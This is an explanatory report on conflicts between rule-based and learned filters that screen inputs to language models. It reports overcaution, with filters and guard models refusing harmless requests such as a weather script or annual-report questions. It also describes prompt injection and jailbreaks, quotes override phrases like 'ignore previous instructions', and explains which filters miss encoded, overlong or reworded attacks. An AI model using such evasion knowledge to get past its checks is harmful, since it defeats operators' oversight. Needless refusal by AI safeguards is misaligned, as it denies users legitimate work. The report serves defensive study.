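# Conflicts between rule-based and learned filters on inputs to language models

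## What rule-based and learned filters do with an input

Many chat assistants, customer-service tools and coding agents built on large language models have a filter, a separate piece of software that reads each incoming text and decides whether the model should see it. The filter's verdict is usually either flag or pass. Many applications use both a rule-based filter and a learned one. A rule-based filter applies conditions that a person has written, such as a list of banned words, a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters) or a checksum on a card number. A learned filter is itself a model, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The two kinds of filter conflict when they apply the same policy to the same text and return opposite verdicts.

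### What reaches the model, and what operators want to keep out

The user's own prompt is often a small part of what a model reads. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, an assistant that answers questions from company documents first fetches passages that seem relevant and pastes them into the model's input. An agent, meaning a model that can call outside programs ("tools"), also reads each tool's description, the parameters it accepts and whatever text it returns. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, trace these channels for agents built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from late 2024 for connecting models to tools. They note that a language model has no syntactic means of separating instructions from data, so every channel that carries text to it can also carry instructions the operator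 never wrote. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, considers an attacker who cannot change the user's request, the agent or the filter, and can only write a calendar entry, a product review or an answer on a question-and-answer site that the agent will later read.

Operators use filters to check inputs for content they do not allow (such as incitement to violence), private data (such as passwords, access keys and card numbers), and attacks on the model (such as prompt injection and jailbreaks). Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to replace the instructions the application gave it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its makers trained it to refuse.

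A filter for one of these targets may be useless against another. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a classifier that labels a prompt malicious only if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". The classifier's policy therefore covers a polite request to disregard all earlier instructions and write a poem, but not a bare question about making a weapon. A word list of weapon terms would flag the question and pass the request. Neither filter has made a mistake, because their policies differ. A disagreement counts as a conflict only when both filters apply the same policy.

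Speed is one reason to run both kinds of filter. The rule engine that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per request on a laptop. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured about 44 milliseconds for Meta's small classifier and 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 called over a network as a judge. The tests ran on different machines, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

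Rules are also quick to change. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues built LlamaFirewall, the open-source guardrail software that Meta runs in production, so that any developer who can write a regular expression or a prompt can add a scanner to it. Operators can deploy a new expression the same afternoon, whereas retraining a classifier requires new labelled examples. An expression also matches text with a fixed format more dependably than a model would. Access keys for Amazon's cloud service, for example, begin with fixed letters. But a written rule cannot recognise an attack phrased in words that nobody thought to list, so operators use a learned filter for those attacks.

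### One sentence through a rule-based filter

Take a sentence that somebody setting up a router might type:

> Please explain why the setup instructions tell me to ignore the password prompt.

The input is harmless, but it contains the words "ignore", "instructions" and "password". Words like these, which appear in many attacks as well as in ordinary writing, are called trigger words.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a rule engine in enough detail to trace the sentence through it. The engine is part of CASCADE, their layered defence for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, but can also run alone.

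The engine first normalises the input, rewriting the text in a standard form. Unicode, the catalogue that gives every character in every script a number, allows several ways of writing what looks like the same letter. The engine applies a form called NFKD, which splits an accented letter into a plain letter and an accent, and replaces typographic variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary ones. NFKD does not change a Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a", so the engine converts such look-alikes in a separate step. Another step replaces digits and symbols that stand in for letters, so that "passw0rd" becomes "password". The router sentence needs none of these steps because it is already written in ordinary letters.

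The engine then runs seven decoders, for Base64, ROT13, percent-encoding, octal, hexadecimal, HTML entities and Unicode escapes. These are standard ways of writing text as other text, and most have everyday uses. Percent-encoding, for example, turns a space in a web address into "%20". The engine decodes before it matches because a word list would match nothing in encoded text, but this input contains nothing to decode.

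The engine then keeps four versions of the text, called views: the original, the normalised text, a version with repeated characters compressed, and a lowercase version. Keeping the original is sensible because normalisation destroys information. For example, it can corrupt a serial number by turning its zeros and ones into letters.

Pattern matching follows. The engine has 93 regular expressions and runs each of them against all four views, which makes 372 checks for a single input. The expressions fall into seven categories:

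| Category | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Direct injection | 19 |
| High-risk indirect injection | 17 |
| Jailbreak | 16 |
| Prompt leakage (attempts to extract the application's own instructions) | 14 |
| Tool abuse | 11 |
| Data exfiltration (attempts to send data out) | 11 |
| Low-risk indirect injection | 5 |

The engine also checks single words, using a further 50 signal terms to score context. It assigns each text an injection mode: direct, indirect, hybrid or none. The mode depends on words that express control ("ignore", "override", "bypass"), words for secrets ("token", "password") and words about governance ("instructions", "policy", "developer"). The router sentence contains one word of each kind, as well as "explain". The engine treats "explain", "debug" and "fix" as markers of ordinary work, which suppress weak signals.

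Finally the engine combines the base scores of the categories with the signals into a risk score from 0 to 100. With *m* for the mode and *r* for the risk score, the published condition is:

flag if *m* ≠ none or *r* > 50; otherwise pass.

Because the two conditions are joined by "or", the engine flags any input whose mode isn't "none", whatever its score. If the trigger words outweigh "explain" and the mode is direct, the engine flags the router sentence even at a risk score of 10. If "explain" suppresses them, the mode is none, and the sentence passes unless something else raises its score above 50. In either case, a developer can trace the verdict to particular words and expressions and edit them. The engine also gave the same verdict to every text within each of the 1,120 groups of identical texts in the paper's test corpus.

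The full CASCADE pipeline adds a stage that compares meanings and a stage that sets the final verdict. It also calls a different rule module instead of this engine. That module applies the same flagging condition but assigns different modes and scores, so a figure for "CASCADE's rules" may refer to either the engine or the module.

### The same sentence through a learned filter

Llama Prompt Guard 2, the classifier from Meta's model card above, dates from 2025. It comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for the millions of parameters in the main body of each network. On its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta presents it as the current version and tells users of the first Prompt Guard to migrate. Other groups have since released newer detectors, and Liu's test of fifteen, published in October 2026, includes several from that year.

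Before text reaches the classifier, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The network uses this number to look up a vector, a list of values it can compute with. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokeniser keeps whole and another cuts into "dog" and "s". The vocabulary is built from strings that occur frequently in a body of text, so common words tend to stay whole and rare spellings tend to break into pieces.

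Tokenisers differ in whether and how they normalise Unicode. If a tokeniser does not merge look-alike characters, a word with one Cyrillic letter in it becomes a different series of numbers from the word it resembles. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that were identical except for their tokenisers and tested them on altered questions, including some with swapped Latin and Cyrillic letters. All fourteen struggled with unusual Unicode formatting, though some much less than others. These models were trained to complete text, not to filter it, so the result applies to filters only by analogy. Meta evidently expected similar problems in filters, since it modified Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser to withstand inserted spaces and artificially fragmented words.

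Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, which is enough for the thirteen-word router sentence but far too little for a long document. Meta advises splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel, so a sentence that crosses a boundary reaches the classifier in two pieces. Without splitting, the result depends on the software around the classifier. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, which includes a different trained detector with a limit of 2,048 tokens, now blocks anything longer. Earlier versions classified only the beginning of an oversized message and could let the whole message through. A regular expression has no comparable limit, so the two kinds of filter may not check the same words in a long text.

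The network is an encoder, which reads a whole segment at once and computes for each token a new vector that depends on its neighbours. "Ignore" in front of "the password prompt" can therefore get a different vector from "ignore" in front of "your previous instructions". A word list captures this difference only if somebody writes it in. Meta built the 86M version from mDeBERTa, Microsoft's multilingual encoder. It trained the network on ordinary web text, user prompts, known attacks and injections of its own making, and added a penalty to the training objective to keep the network from fitting too closely to the harmless examples in the data.

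The last layer produces two numbers, *z*(malicious) and *z*(benign), and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*z*(malicious) / (e^*z*(malicious) + e^*z*(benign)).

Meta's developer page lists a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" and then asks for something unsafe. One has to run the network to find the score of the router sentence, because nobody can work it out by reading the weights. Even a short, innocent text can get a high score. Liu found that PIGuard, another small classifier, gives the maximum score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", the message a banking tool returns after a successful password change.

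The filter compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, describes the simplest arrangement, in which a prompt is valid if the benign class has the higher probability. Because the two classes' probabilities add up to 1, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The network doesn't fix that number, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise it. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for every category of harm. In one configuration, the thresholds for text prompts range from 10% to 87%, so a prompt that scores 50% would be flagged in one category but pass in another.

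A score of 0.01 does not necessarily mean a 1% chance of an attack. Lan and colleagues tested this on 47,611 inputs, most of them attacks. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed at a threshold of 0.5 had an average score of 0.0107. If the scores were reliable probabilities, about one in a hundred of such inputs would have been an attack, but all of these were. Temperature scaling, a standard statistical correction, divides the number behind each score by a constant chosen on separate data. It made the scores less extreme, but it cannot move a score across 0.5 or change the order of two inputs, so the classifier still missed the same attacks.

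### Guard models

Some learned filters, called guard models, are language models adapted to judge text instead of continuing it. Mistral released one, Shieldstral, on August 4, 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and takes three fields as input: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question about the text, and the text itself.

The operator writes the policy as a question in plain language. The reason, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), is that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. The right answer for the router sentence also depends on the question. It is no if the question is whether the text tries to override an AI system's instructions, but yes if the question is whether the text mentions passwords, and in the second case a word list that flags "password" would agree.

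As *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, explains, the model processes all three fields in one pass, and only two candidates for the next token matter, "yes" and "no". The score is

*s* = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no)),

the same formula as before with different labels. Suppose the model gave "yes" a probability of 9% and "no" one of 81%, with the remaining 10% spread over other words. The score would be 9/(9 + 81), or 0.10, well under the default threshold of 0.5.

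The training data had to include texts whose correct answer changes with the question, or the question would have no effect. The developers had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated a chosen policy category but not a closely related one. They then paired each rewritten text with one question whose answer is yes and another whose answer is no. Such pairs account for about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training samples. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends keeping inputs within the 32,000 tokens used in training and warns that very long documents and encoded or transliterated text can make the scores less reliable. CASCADE's decoders address the same problem with encoded text, so normalising and decoding inputs first could help a learned filter as much as a rule-based one.

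A guard model may also give more than two verdicts. *Qwen3Guard*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a model that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Anyone comparing it with a filter that only flags or passes text has to decide whether "controversial" counts as flagged or passed. Mistral's benchmark tables report the average of the results from counting it each way.

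### Recall, false positives and the four joint outcomes

Two rates describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since flagging everything gives a recall of 100% and flagging nothing gives a false-positive rate of zero.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) shows why recall and false-positive rate should be read together. On documents fetched for question answering, a classifier from the company ProtectAI had a recall of 88.8% and a false-positive rate of 7.0%. Meta's first Prompt Guard had a slightly higher recall, 90.0%, but it also flagged 69.0% of the harmless documents. Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content in general, had a recall of 43.7% and a false-positive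 rate of 45.9%. It flagged harmful and harmless documents almost equally often, probably because it was applied to a policy it had not learned.

The measured rates also depend as much on the test inputs as on the filter. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 has a recall of 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, measured on a private collection of jailbreaks. At the same false-positive rate, Lan and colleagues measured a recall of 1.2%. Most of their attacks came from BIPIA, a public collection of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Liu also found the classifier weak on BIPIA, at 10.4%, though it reached 69.4% on tool outputs from another benchmark. Part of the gap probably again comes from a difference in policy, since many BIPIA attacks only add an unrelated task to a document, while Meta's definition covers explicit attempts to override instructions.

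With two filters, each input has one of four joint outcomes. What an outcome means depends on whether the input really is harmful:

| Rule-based filter | Learned filter | Harmless input | Harmful input |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | both wrong | both right |
| flag | pass | conflict, rule-based filter wrong | conflict, learned filter wrong |
| pass | flag | conflict, learned filter wrong | conflict, rule-based filter wrong |
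| pass | pass | both right | both wrong |

A double fault occurs when both filters give the same wrong verdict. Their outputs alone don't reveal the error, because the filters also agree when both are right.

When the two filters conflict, one of them must be wrong, because the input either breaches the policy or does not. Which one is more likely to be wrong can depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. In an invented example, a rule-based filter has a recall of 60%, a learned filter has a recall of 90%, both have a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. In a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless inputs, the learned filter flags about 1,800 harmful inputs and 238 harmless ones that the rule-based filter passes, so it is right in 88% of these conflicts. If the same filters screen 10,000 inputs of which only 100 are harmful, which is closer to real use, the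 learned filter flags 36 harmful inputs and about 470 harmless ones that the rule-based filter passes, so it is right in only 7% of these conflicts.

The separate rates do not determine how often conflicts occur, either. Among harmless inputs,

conflict rate = (false-positive rate of the rule-based filter) + (false-positive rate of the learned filter) − 2 × (share that both flag).

If one filter flags 6% of harmless inputs and the other flags 10%, they conflict on between 4% of those inputs, if the second filter also flags everything the first does, and 16%, if they flag none in common. The same formula applies to harmful inputs, with recall in place of the false-positive rate. Measuring how often two filters disagree requires running both on the same inputs and recording each filter's verdict on each input.

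Some systems can also refer an input to a person or a slower model. CASCADE's pipeline has three verdicts, allow, review and block, and Lan and colleagues test a similar scheme. Fitting such a system into the table requires deciding whether a referral counts as a flag. The false-positive rate of CASCADE's pipeline is 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if they don't.

### Perplexity heuristics

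Perplexity filters are partly learned and partly rule-based, because they apply fixed cut-offs to a score from a language model. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking every token from 50 equally likely candidates. Strings of random characters score much higher than ordinary prose, which scores low. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library computes perplexity with gpt2-large, an old and small model by today's standards, and compares it with fixed cut-offs in two ways.

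One heuristic divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags the input if the result exceeds 89.79. High values come from texts that are both long and fluent, as elaborate jailbreak prompts often are. NVIDIA set this threshold at the average for a collection of known jailbreaks; the average for other prompts was 27.11. At this threshold, the heuristic detects 31.19% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%.

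The other heuristic, which applies to texts of more than 20 words, computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the text if either exceeds 1845.65. It targets automated attacks that attach a string of optimised nonsense to a request. NVIDIA reports that the heuristic detects 49 of 50 such attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. The detection figure deserves little weight because NVIDIA set the cut-off at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guarantees 49 detections.

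Neither heuristic can flag the router sentence. It has 13 words, too few for the check on beginnings and ends. It also has 80 characters, and since perplexity is never below 1, its length divided by its perplexity cannot exceed 80, which is too low to be flagged. A reader can work this out from the written rules, but could not predict a trained classifier's result in the same way.

*Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, a survey by Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), classifies perplexity filters as rule-based, and NVIDIA lists its heuristics separately from its trained detector. The model that produces the score, gpt2-large, learned to predict text and never saw an example labelled as an attack. Labelled examples were used only to choose the cut-off, which is a plain number in a configuration file. Having a score and a cut-off does not settle whether a filter is learned,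 since CASCADE's rule engine has both. There is still a fair case for calling perplexity filters learned, because the score comes from a neural network rather than from conditions someone wrote down, and what the network learned affects which inputs are flagged. NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and on text in languages other than English.

In this report, a filter is learned if it was trained on labelled examples and rule-based if it was not, so a perplexity heuristic counts as rule-based. A rule-based filter and a learned filter conflict when, for example, the heuristic flags a long German email that Prompt Guard 2 passes. A disagreement between the heuristic and a word list is between two rule-based filters.

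## Harmless inputs on which the filters conflict

A harmless input on which two filters conflict usually resembles something the operator wants to stop. It may contain a word from a typical attack, a question about a password, a quoted attack, code that opens a network connection, or a mention of a group that is often the target of abuse. Either filter can flag it by mistake. A trained classifier can also learn the same mistake that a word list makes, in which case the two don't conflict.

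### Trigger words in ordinary sentences

"You are now subscribed to our newsletter" is an ordinary sentence, but attackers also use the words "you are now" to give a model a new role. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists the phrase among its attack signatures. A rule that flags those three words also flags the newsletter, while a classifier trained on many subscription notices will probably pass it. A longer pattern could avoid flagging newsletters, but it would miss attacks with slightly different wording.

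Coincidental matches can outnumber real attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched a month of bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded text by AI review tools and the code's owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. The largest group of false alarms, 53, was ordinary English that happened to match, such as "return exactly" and "new instructions". Nakibly and Babo didn't run a trained detector on the same candidates, so the figures measure the phrase search's errors but not how often a classifier would disagree with it.

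Sometimes the rule-based filter is correct. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that a language model wrote around trigger words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that the regular expressions in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source detector, flagged only 3 of these prompts.

The low number of false alarms on NotInject is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same expressions flagged almost nothing on one public collection of injections, where their F1 was 0.033. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful), and a perfect filter scores 1. Munirathinam then added a detector that compares each input with known attacks word by word and gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. F1 rose to 0.378, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 3 to 13. One of the wrongly flagged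 prompts asked for "the instructions for a chemistry demonstration", which is close in wording to a request for the application's own instructions.

### How a classifier learns the rule's mistake

Training rewards a classifier for separating harmful examples from harmless ones, regardless of how it does so. If "ignore" occurs in many of the attacks and few of the harmless texts, the network can get most examples right by treating the word itself as a sign of an attack, which researchers call a shortcut. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, point out that the usual training objective does not require a guard model to account for the rest of the input.

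Li and Liu give the example "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", which ProtectAI's classifier labels as an injection. A word list that contains "ignore" would also flag it, so both filters would be wrong about a harmless input.

The shortcut is easiest to see in a simple classifier. One of the detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) adds up weights for each word and two-word phrase, much like a word list whose entries count for different amounts. Training gave high weights to words such as "disregard" and "instructions". The detector gave a score of 0.717, above its threshold of 0.518, to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

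Neural networks have no such list of weights to read. Li and Liu plotted the attention in ProtectAI's classifier, meaning how strongly the network draws on each token when it processes the others, and found it concentrated on "ignore". This suggests that the word influences the verdict, but as Lek and colleagues note, attention doesn't show which tokens change the verdict.

Li and Liu ran a more direct test on their own classifier, InjecGuard, by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so every token that the classifier flagged exposed a shortcut. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its recall rose from about 76% to 77%. When they continued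 the old classifier's training instead, it let through only 68.1% of the prompts, so the shortcut seems hard to remove once a network has learned it.

### NotInject results in 2024 and 2026

Li and Liu's original results are now history, since Meta and others have replaced several of the filters, but they show how bad the problem was. Every NotInject prompt is harmless, so each flag is a false positive:

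| Filter (2024) | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta's first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

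The first three filters flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their results on NotInject. The results for ProtectAI's classifier are better evidence of a shortcut, because it flagged harmless prompts with trigger words about three times as often as those without.

Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 prompts and Munirathinam's expressions flagged 3, so the two filters conflict on at least 333 of them. Prompt Guard is wrong in nearly all of those cases.

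In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published results on the same prompts for eight guard models. They split the results by the number of trigger words in the prompt, with 113 prompts in each group:

| Guard model (2026) | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
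| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates are much lower than in 2024, but the two tables don't establish a trend because they mostly cover different kinds of detector. Most of those in the 2024 table were built to detect prompt injection, while these guard models look for unsafe content, and a harmless prompt containing "ignore" has little to do with their policy. Llama Guard 3, the only model in both tables, flagged one prompt each time. The counts are also small. Granite Guardian's rise from 1.77% to 10.62% is from 2 prompts to 12, and Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is 4 prompts. Still, no model's rate falls as trigger words are added, which is consistent with the words themselves raising the score.

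LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it tests which label better predicts the text. It hides some of the words and tries to fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. With *x* for the text, the score is

*s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe),

and the model flags the text if *s* is above zero. Every word contributes to both terms, so one alarming word should have less influence on the verdict.

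Lek and colleagues credit this method for the row of zeros in the NotInject table. The table doesn't prove that the method is responsible, because ShieldGemma, a conventional guard model, has the same zeros. LLaDA-Guard still wrongly flags other harmless inputs, including 12.1% of PHTest, a set of prompts with alarming wording such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23.0% of the set and the smaller Granite Guardian 72.1%.

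### Questions about passwords and credentials

Somebody testing an app might ask, "How do I override the token expiry on my test account?" The rule engine that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe may flag the question because it contains "override" and "token", although the user only wants to change a setting. A classifier that uses the whole sentence could well pass it.

Rules that search for the secrets themselves can also flag harmless inputs. For example, a regular expression for access keys matches a made-up key in a tutorial because it has the same format as a live one.

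Learned filters also make mistakes on harmless inputs. In Liu's test, PIGuard gave "Password updated." the maximum score, even though Li and Liu had retrained this classifier, earlier called InjecGuard, specifically to stop it from reacting to single words. A word list for prompt injection would pass that message unless somebody had listed "password" on its own.

Lek and colleagues found a similar reaction in general guard models. They gave each model prompts about someone's credit card details a few words at a time and recorded the score after each step. In the conventional models, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict. Moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the decision, even though the request stayed the same. One variant made the card's owner fictional, to test whether the models would use that context or react to the phrase alone.

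### Discussion and quotation of attacks

A company's training slides might warn staff about emails that contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A regular expression for that phrase matches the slides, because it cannot distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. The same happens with text written by security researchers, teachers and people who build filters. Of the 116 false alarms that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and another 12 were tests of software meant to detect or clean up such text.

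A learned filter can in principle use the surrounding words to recognise a quotation, but often doesn't. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the way models behave. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday traffic, but it matters a lot to an operator whose users work in security.

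Shire and Kim trained three types of detector and tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, but found no setting with an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The best average false-positive rate they reached was 22.6%. A harmless question about an attack can evidently score as high as the attack itself, in which case no threshold separates the two.

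They also added harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data, much as Li and Liu had done. This nearly eliminated false positives on the 600 prompts written for the benchmark, but the false positive rate on the public prompts remained far above 10%, and adding more such training prompts didn't help. The result casts some doubt on InjecGuard's improvement, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the texts Li and Liu used for retraining and the NotInject prompts they used for testing. The classifier may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini's harmless prompts look like.

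Some texts cannot be classified as harmless or malicious from their wording alone. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that is invisible on the web page but reaches an AI agent, and found 2,281 cases in which the hidden text addressed an agent. About two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents, such as which task an agent had claimed. An instruction to skip an issue is configuration if it comes from the project, while an outsider's instruction to skip a security check is an attack. A filter that receives only the text, whether rule-based or learned, cannot check who wrote it.

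### Ordinary code that matches a security pattern

Much harmless code opens network connections, runs commands and queries databases, just as malicious code does. NVIDIA's official tutorial *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails* gives an example that uses YARA rules, a format that security teams have long used to describe malware. Each rule lists pieces of text and a logical condition on which of them must be present. NVIDIA's default rules cover several types of attack on databases and web pages, as well as Python code that uses the network or the system's command line.

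The tutorial sends the model this request:

> Write a Python script that uses requests and urllib to fetch weather data.

The user gets a refusal stating that the output triggered a rule against code exploitation. "Requests" and "urllib" are standard tools for fetching web pages, and a script that downloads a forecast almost always needs a tool like them.

The rules in this setup check only the model's output, and the refusal replaces the script that the model wrote. The tutorial also doesn't run a learned filter for comparison, so its example doesn't show a conflict between two input filters. Such a conflict could arise if an operator applied similar rules to prompts and a user pasted in a weather script to ask why it keeps timing out. The rules could block the question, but a classifier trained on prompt injections would be unlikely to flag it.

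Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on how the code will be used. NVIDIA recommends these rules mainly for agents, which may run the code the model writes, and an operator might not want an agent to open network connections. The refusal is a false positive if the user only wants to read the script. The tutorial also shows a custom rule that matches the single word "ethernet" and so blocks the answer to "Explain Ethernet headers."

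### Identity terms and word lists

A clinic might write, "We offer sexual-health advice to transgender patients." A list of sexual vocabulary could flag the sentence for the word "sexual", regardless of the rest of the sentence. A learned filter might classify the sentence as medical advice, but it might also flag it because "transgender" often appeared near abuse or pornography in its training data.

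Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four of the systems are filters that developers use to clean training data, and three are guard models. The table shows how often each flagged sentences that mention cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) and transgender people:

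| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | list of sexual vocabulary | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The sexual-vocabulary list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people at least about 1.5 times as often. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men.

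Hatebase moved in the opposite direction. Stranisci and colleagues attribute this to the list's slurs, which target other groups and include no vocabulary about transgender people. The list would also pass abuse of transgender people that used words not on it, so its lower rate does not show fairer treatment.

The differences between groups are more informative than the absolute rates, because it isn't clear which sentences the rates cover. Stranisci and colleagues say the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged. The four filters' rates would then have to add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The comparison between groups also doesn't control for what else the sentences contain. If the web sentences about transgender people include more pornographic advertising, some of the additional flags are correct.

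Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged, which is some evidence that many flags were unwarranted. However, the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding what to remove from training data, not whether to block a prompt.

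The systems also have different policies, so a disagreement between a list of sexual words and a general guard model is not always a conflict in this report's sense. A harmless sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it is a closer example. Both word lists passed it, but Dolma's classifier wrongly flagged it as toxic, even though it contains no identity term or obvious trigger word.

### Financial questions blocked because of their context

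Names and political events can set off a filter just as trigger words do, even when the user never mentions them. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty models about figures such as revenue and cash flow in companies' annual reports, and supplied five passages from the report with each question. Content filters refused 18 of the 23,736 attempts by the eight models from Chinese companies (0.08%), while the other twelve models refused nothing.

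Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which rejected the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Zhipu's GLM 5 refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruptions from protests in Hong Kong. GLM 5 also refused a question about a Thai company, but Spörer could not identify a reason.

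Refusals can come from outside the model itself, as happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own service rejected 20 of Spörer's questions as "high risk", but the model answered the same questions when Spörer sent them through another company's service. Fourteen of the 20 concerned Ralph Lauren, Kweichow Moutai and a Chinese state-owned bank. The other six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

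Spörer saw only the error messages, which don't show how the filters work. A list of names and phrases, a trained classifier, or a combination of the two could produce most of these refusals. The Nintendo refusals fit a simple list of political terms less well, though a list can contain entries an outsider wouldn't expect. Spörer inferred the triggers from the passages and does not report removing the suspected names and resending the questions, which would have been a more direct test. There is also no result from a second filter on the same requests, so it isn't known whether a rule-based and a learned filter would conflict on these harmless questions.

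## Harmful inputs that only one kind of filter catches

When two filters conflict on a harmful input, one of them has missed it. It may have no rule for the wording, never have processed the relevant part of the text, or cover a different type of harm. Some properties of an input make a miss by one kind of filter more likely:

| Property of the harmful input | Filter more likely to flag it | Reason |
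|---|---|---|
| Reworded, without known phrases | learned | it can generalise from similar attacks in its training data |
| Encoded or disguised | rule-based, if it decodes the text or measures its form | the classifier may not recognise the altered words |
| Beyond the classifier's length limit | rule-based | a pattern search has no comparable limit |
| In another language | learned, if trained on that language | a phrase list covers only the languages somebody wrote it in |
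| Exact format, such as a key or card number | rule-based | a pattern or checksum tests the format directly |
| Outside one filter's categories | whichever filter covers the harm | the other filter has a different target |
| Harmful only in the action it requests | a fixed rule on tool calls | the text itself looks ordinary |

### Attacks reworded without known phrases

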